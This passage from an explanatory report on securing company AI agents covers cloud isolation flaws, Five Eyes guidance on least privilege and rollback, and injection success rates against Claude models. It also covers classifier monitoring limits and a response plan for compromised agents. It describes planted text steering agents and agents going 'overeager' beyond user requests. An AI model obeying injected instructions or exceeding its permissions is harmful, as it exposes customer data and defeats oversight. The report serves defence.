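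Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google finished fixing it in June 2026. Google told Axios that it knew of no sign that attackers had compromised any customer (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026). Customers could do little to check this themselves, because their logs didn't record the change and a careful attacker could have left the chatbot's visible settings looking normal.

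In 2026, Unit 42 found another case of weak separation on Google's cloud, this time in its Vertex AI service for running agents. A single agent's default permissions gave the researchers access to data across a customer's project and to restricted source code in a project belonging to Google. In both cases, the customer's agents looked separate in the interface, but the platform ran them in a shared environment or gave them far too much access. Putting sensitive agents in their own project would have limited the damage to customers in either case.

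### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, all from countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, combine most of these ideas in their guidance.

The agencies recommend least privilege, with an agent receiving credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them. An agent shouldn't be able to change its own permissions. If it passes authority to another agent without specific approval, that authority should expire, and a record should show who granted it.

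They also want a central service to check identity and permission at every request, not only at startup as in their customer support scenario. Google's agent platform for companies now includes a similar check, which compares each proposed tool call with the user's intent and with plain-language rules, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. Applying a plain-language rule presumably takes a language model, so this check could make mistakes that a fixed permission rule would not.

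The agencies recommend isolating agents by using separate ones for separate functions, strictly controlling what passes between them, and putting high-risk agents in separate domains. They suggest roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", which are much like the two agents that Cheng and Tsao tested.

Rollback means keeping earlier versions of an agent so that the company can return to one that behaved well. The agencies also ask companies to classify actions by how easily they can be reversed, and to require a person's approval before the serious ones. These steps matter because rollback doesn't undo what the agent has already done. A company can correct a changed delivery address if it knows which record changed, but it can't recall a customer list that the agent has emailed to a stranger.

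The guidance lists dozens of measures but doesn't rank them, estimate their costs, or report tests of how well they work together. A small company will have to choose among them, and narrow permissions and isolation are the better place to start because they limit the loss even if nobody notices the attack.

### Low-risk tasks or wider use

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks." They expect companies to give agents little access at first, extend it in stages, and withdraw it after failures. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since dropping a pointless process may be safer.

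The office assistant would fail this test because it reads customer records. Applied strictly, the advice would rule out much of the work companies buy agents to do. It is easier to accept for power stations and defence systems, which are part of what the agencies have in mind.

Anthropic argues for wider use of agents from its own experience. A year earlier, it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. That access is now routine, and Anthropic says it makes its developers more productive. The company divides risk into the chance of a failure, which better training lowers, and the damage a failure could do, which wider access raises. As agents take on work that used to need a person or a team, companies also give up more by not using them, so Anthropic would put a firm limit on the possible damage and then deploy them.

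Anthropic cites results from Gray Swan's benchmark, where a single injection attempt succeeded against its model Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time, and 100 adaptive attempts raised the success rate to 5–6%. Anthropic sells these agents, and it gives no figure for how much they increase productivity. But it does accept that some deployments are too risky, since it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because the possible damage was too great.

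The agencies and Anthropic both assume that agents will sometimes misbehave, and Anthropic's article recommends the agencies' guidance to its readers. The agencies would limit which tasks an agent receives, whereas Anthropic would limit what the agent can reach while doing them. Their disagreement is therefore about how far a company can trust its containment. At Anthropic, the standard virtual machines and operating system controls held, but parts that the company built itself, such as the proxy in Cowork, failed.

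Anthropic's argument is convincing for a coding agent that works on a copy of a project, with no keys and no open network. It is weaker for an assistant that has to read strangers' mail, open customer records and send replies, because containment can't completely block attacks that use those abilities without stopping the assistant from doing its job. The agencies' caution suits such an assistant better, at least until the company has built narrow channels between the assistant's parts.

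### What monitoring can detect

The agencies recommend recording an agent's prompts, tool calls, memory changes and permission changes, and comparing them with its normal behaviour. This works well when an attack departs from that behaviour, such as through a sudden bulk export, the use of a token from an unfamiliar address, or a new instruction added to a memory file at an unusual hour.

Separation makes monitoring easier. The original office assistant queried the customer database all day, so one more query would not have stood out. The mail agent has no reason to touch the database, so even a single blocked attempt is a strong sign that something has misdirected it. The agencies advise companies to review such blocked actions first.

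An injected call can look legitimate in the logs, so Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them. This inspection adds delay and misses some attacks.

False alarms set another limit. Claude Code has an optional mode in which a classifier approves commands in place of the user. Anthropic reports that it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and catches about 83% of "overeager" ones, in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked. Suppose, with an invented rate, that 10 commands in 100,000 are harmful and the classifier catches them equally well. The share of its blocks that are correct would be

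$$\frac{0.83 \times 10}{0.83 \times 10 + 0.004 \times 99{,}990} \approx 2\%$$

About 400 harmless commands would be blocked along with eight harmful ones. This is tolerable if the blocking is automatic, because an agent can usually find another way to do a harmless job. But a security team that had to investigate every block would soon stop looking closely.

Isolation can also hinder monitoring. Companies often run security software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs, but the virtual machine that confines Claude Cowork keeps that software out. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that these logs don't replace live monitoring.

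### Responding to a suspected compromise

The agencies want companies to write and test a procedure for an agent compromise before they need it. The most urgent step is to pause the agent if planted text is steering it, or to cancel its token if a thief has a copy. A company that doesn't yet know the cause should do both at once. A sensible order is:

1. Pause the agent, its scheduled jobs and any agent it has passed work to.
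2. Cancel its grants, tokens, sessions and keys at each platform, working from a clean computer.
3. Save the conversation, the tool results, the memory files and the platforms' logs. Some agents run in containers that vanish when the session ends, so this has to happen before anyone closes them.
4. List everything the credentials permitted, which may be more than the agent normally used. Search any exposed data for further passwords and keys, and replace them.
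5. Find and delete the planted text, including copies in memory, shared documents and project files.
6. Correct altered records and warn people who received messages from the agent.
7. Reconnect the platforms one at a time, with new credentials and narrower permissions.

Payments are an exception to this order. If the agent could approve them, someone should contact the bank straight away, because money gets harder to recover with every hour.

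Investigators can also spread the attack by accident. After the credential exercise at Anthropic, staff shared the instructions that had worked in the company's chat service to discuss them, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The team added a marker to the conversation to detect whether an agent picked up the text. Keeping such samples where no agent can read them is safer.

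Some of these steps depend on the vendor. Dialogflow customers couldn't inspect the environment that Google ran for them, so Varonis could only advise them to look for unusual edits to their chatbots, read the error messages from failed requests, and check that they had approved all the code currently in each chatbot. A company can ask its vendors in advance which records they keep, for how long, and how quickly they will hand them over.
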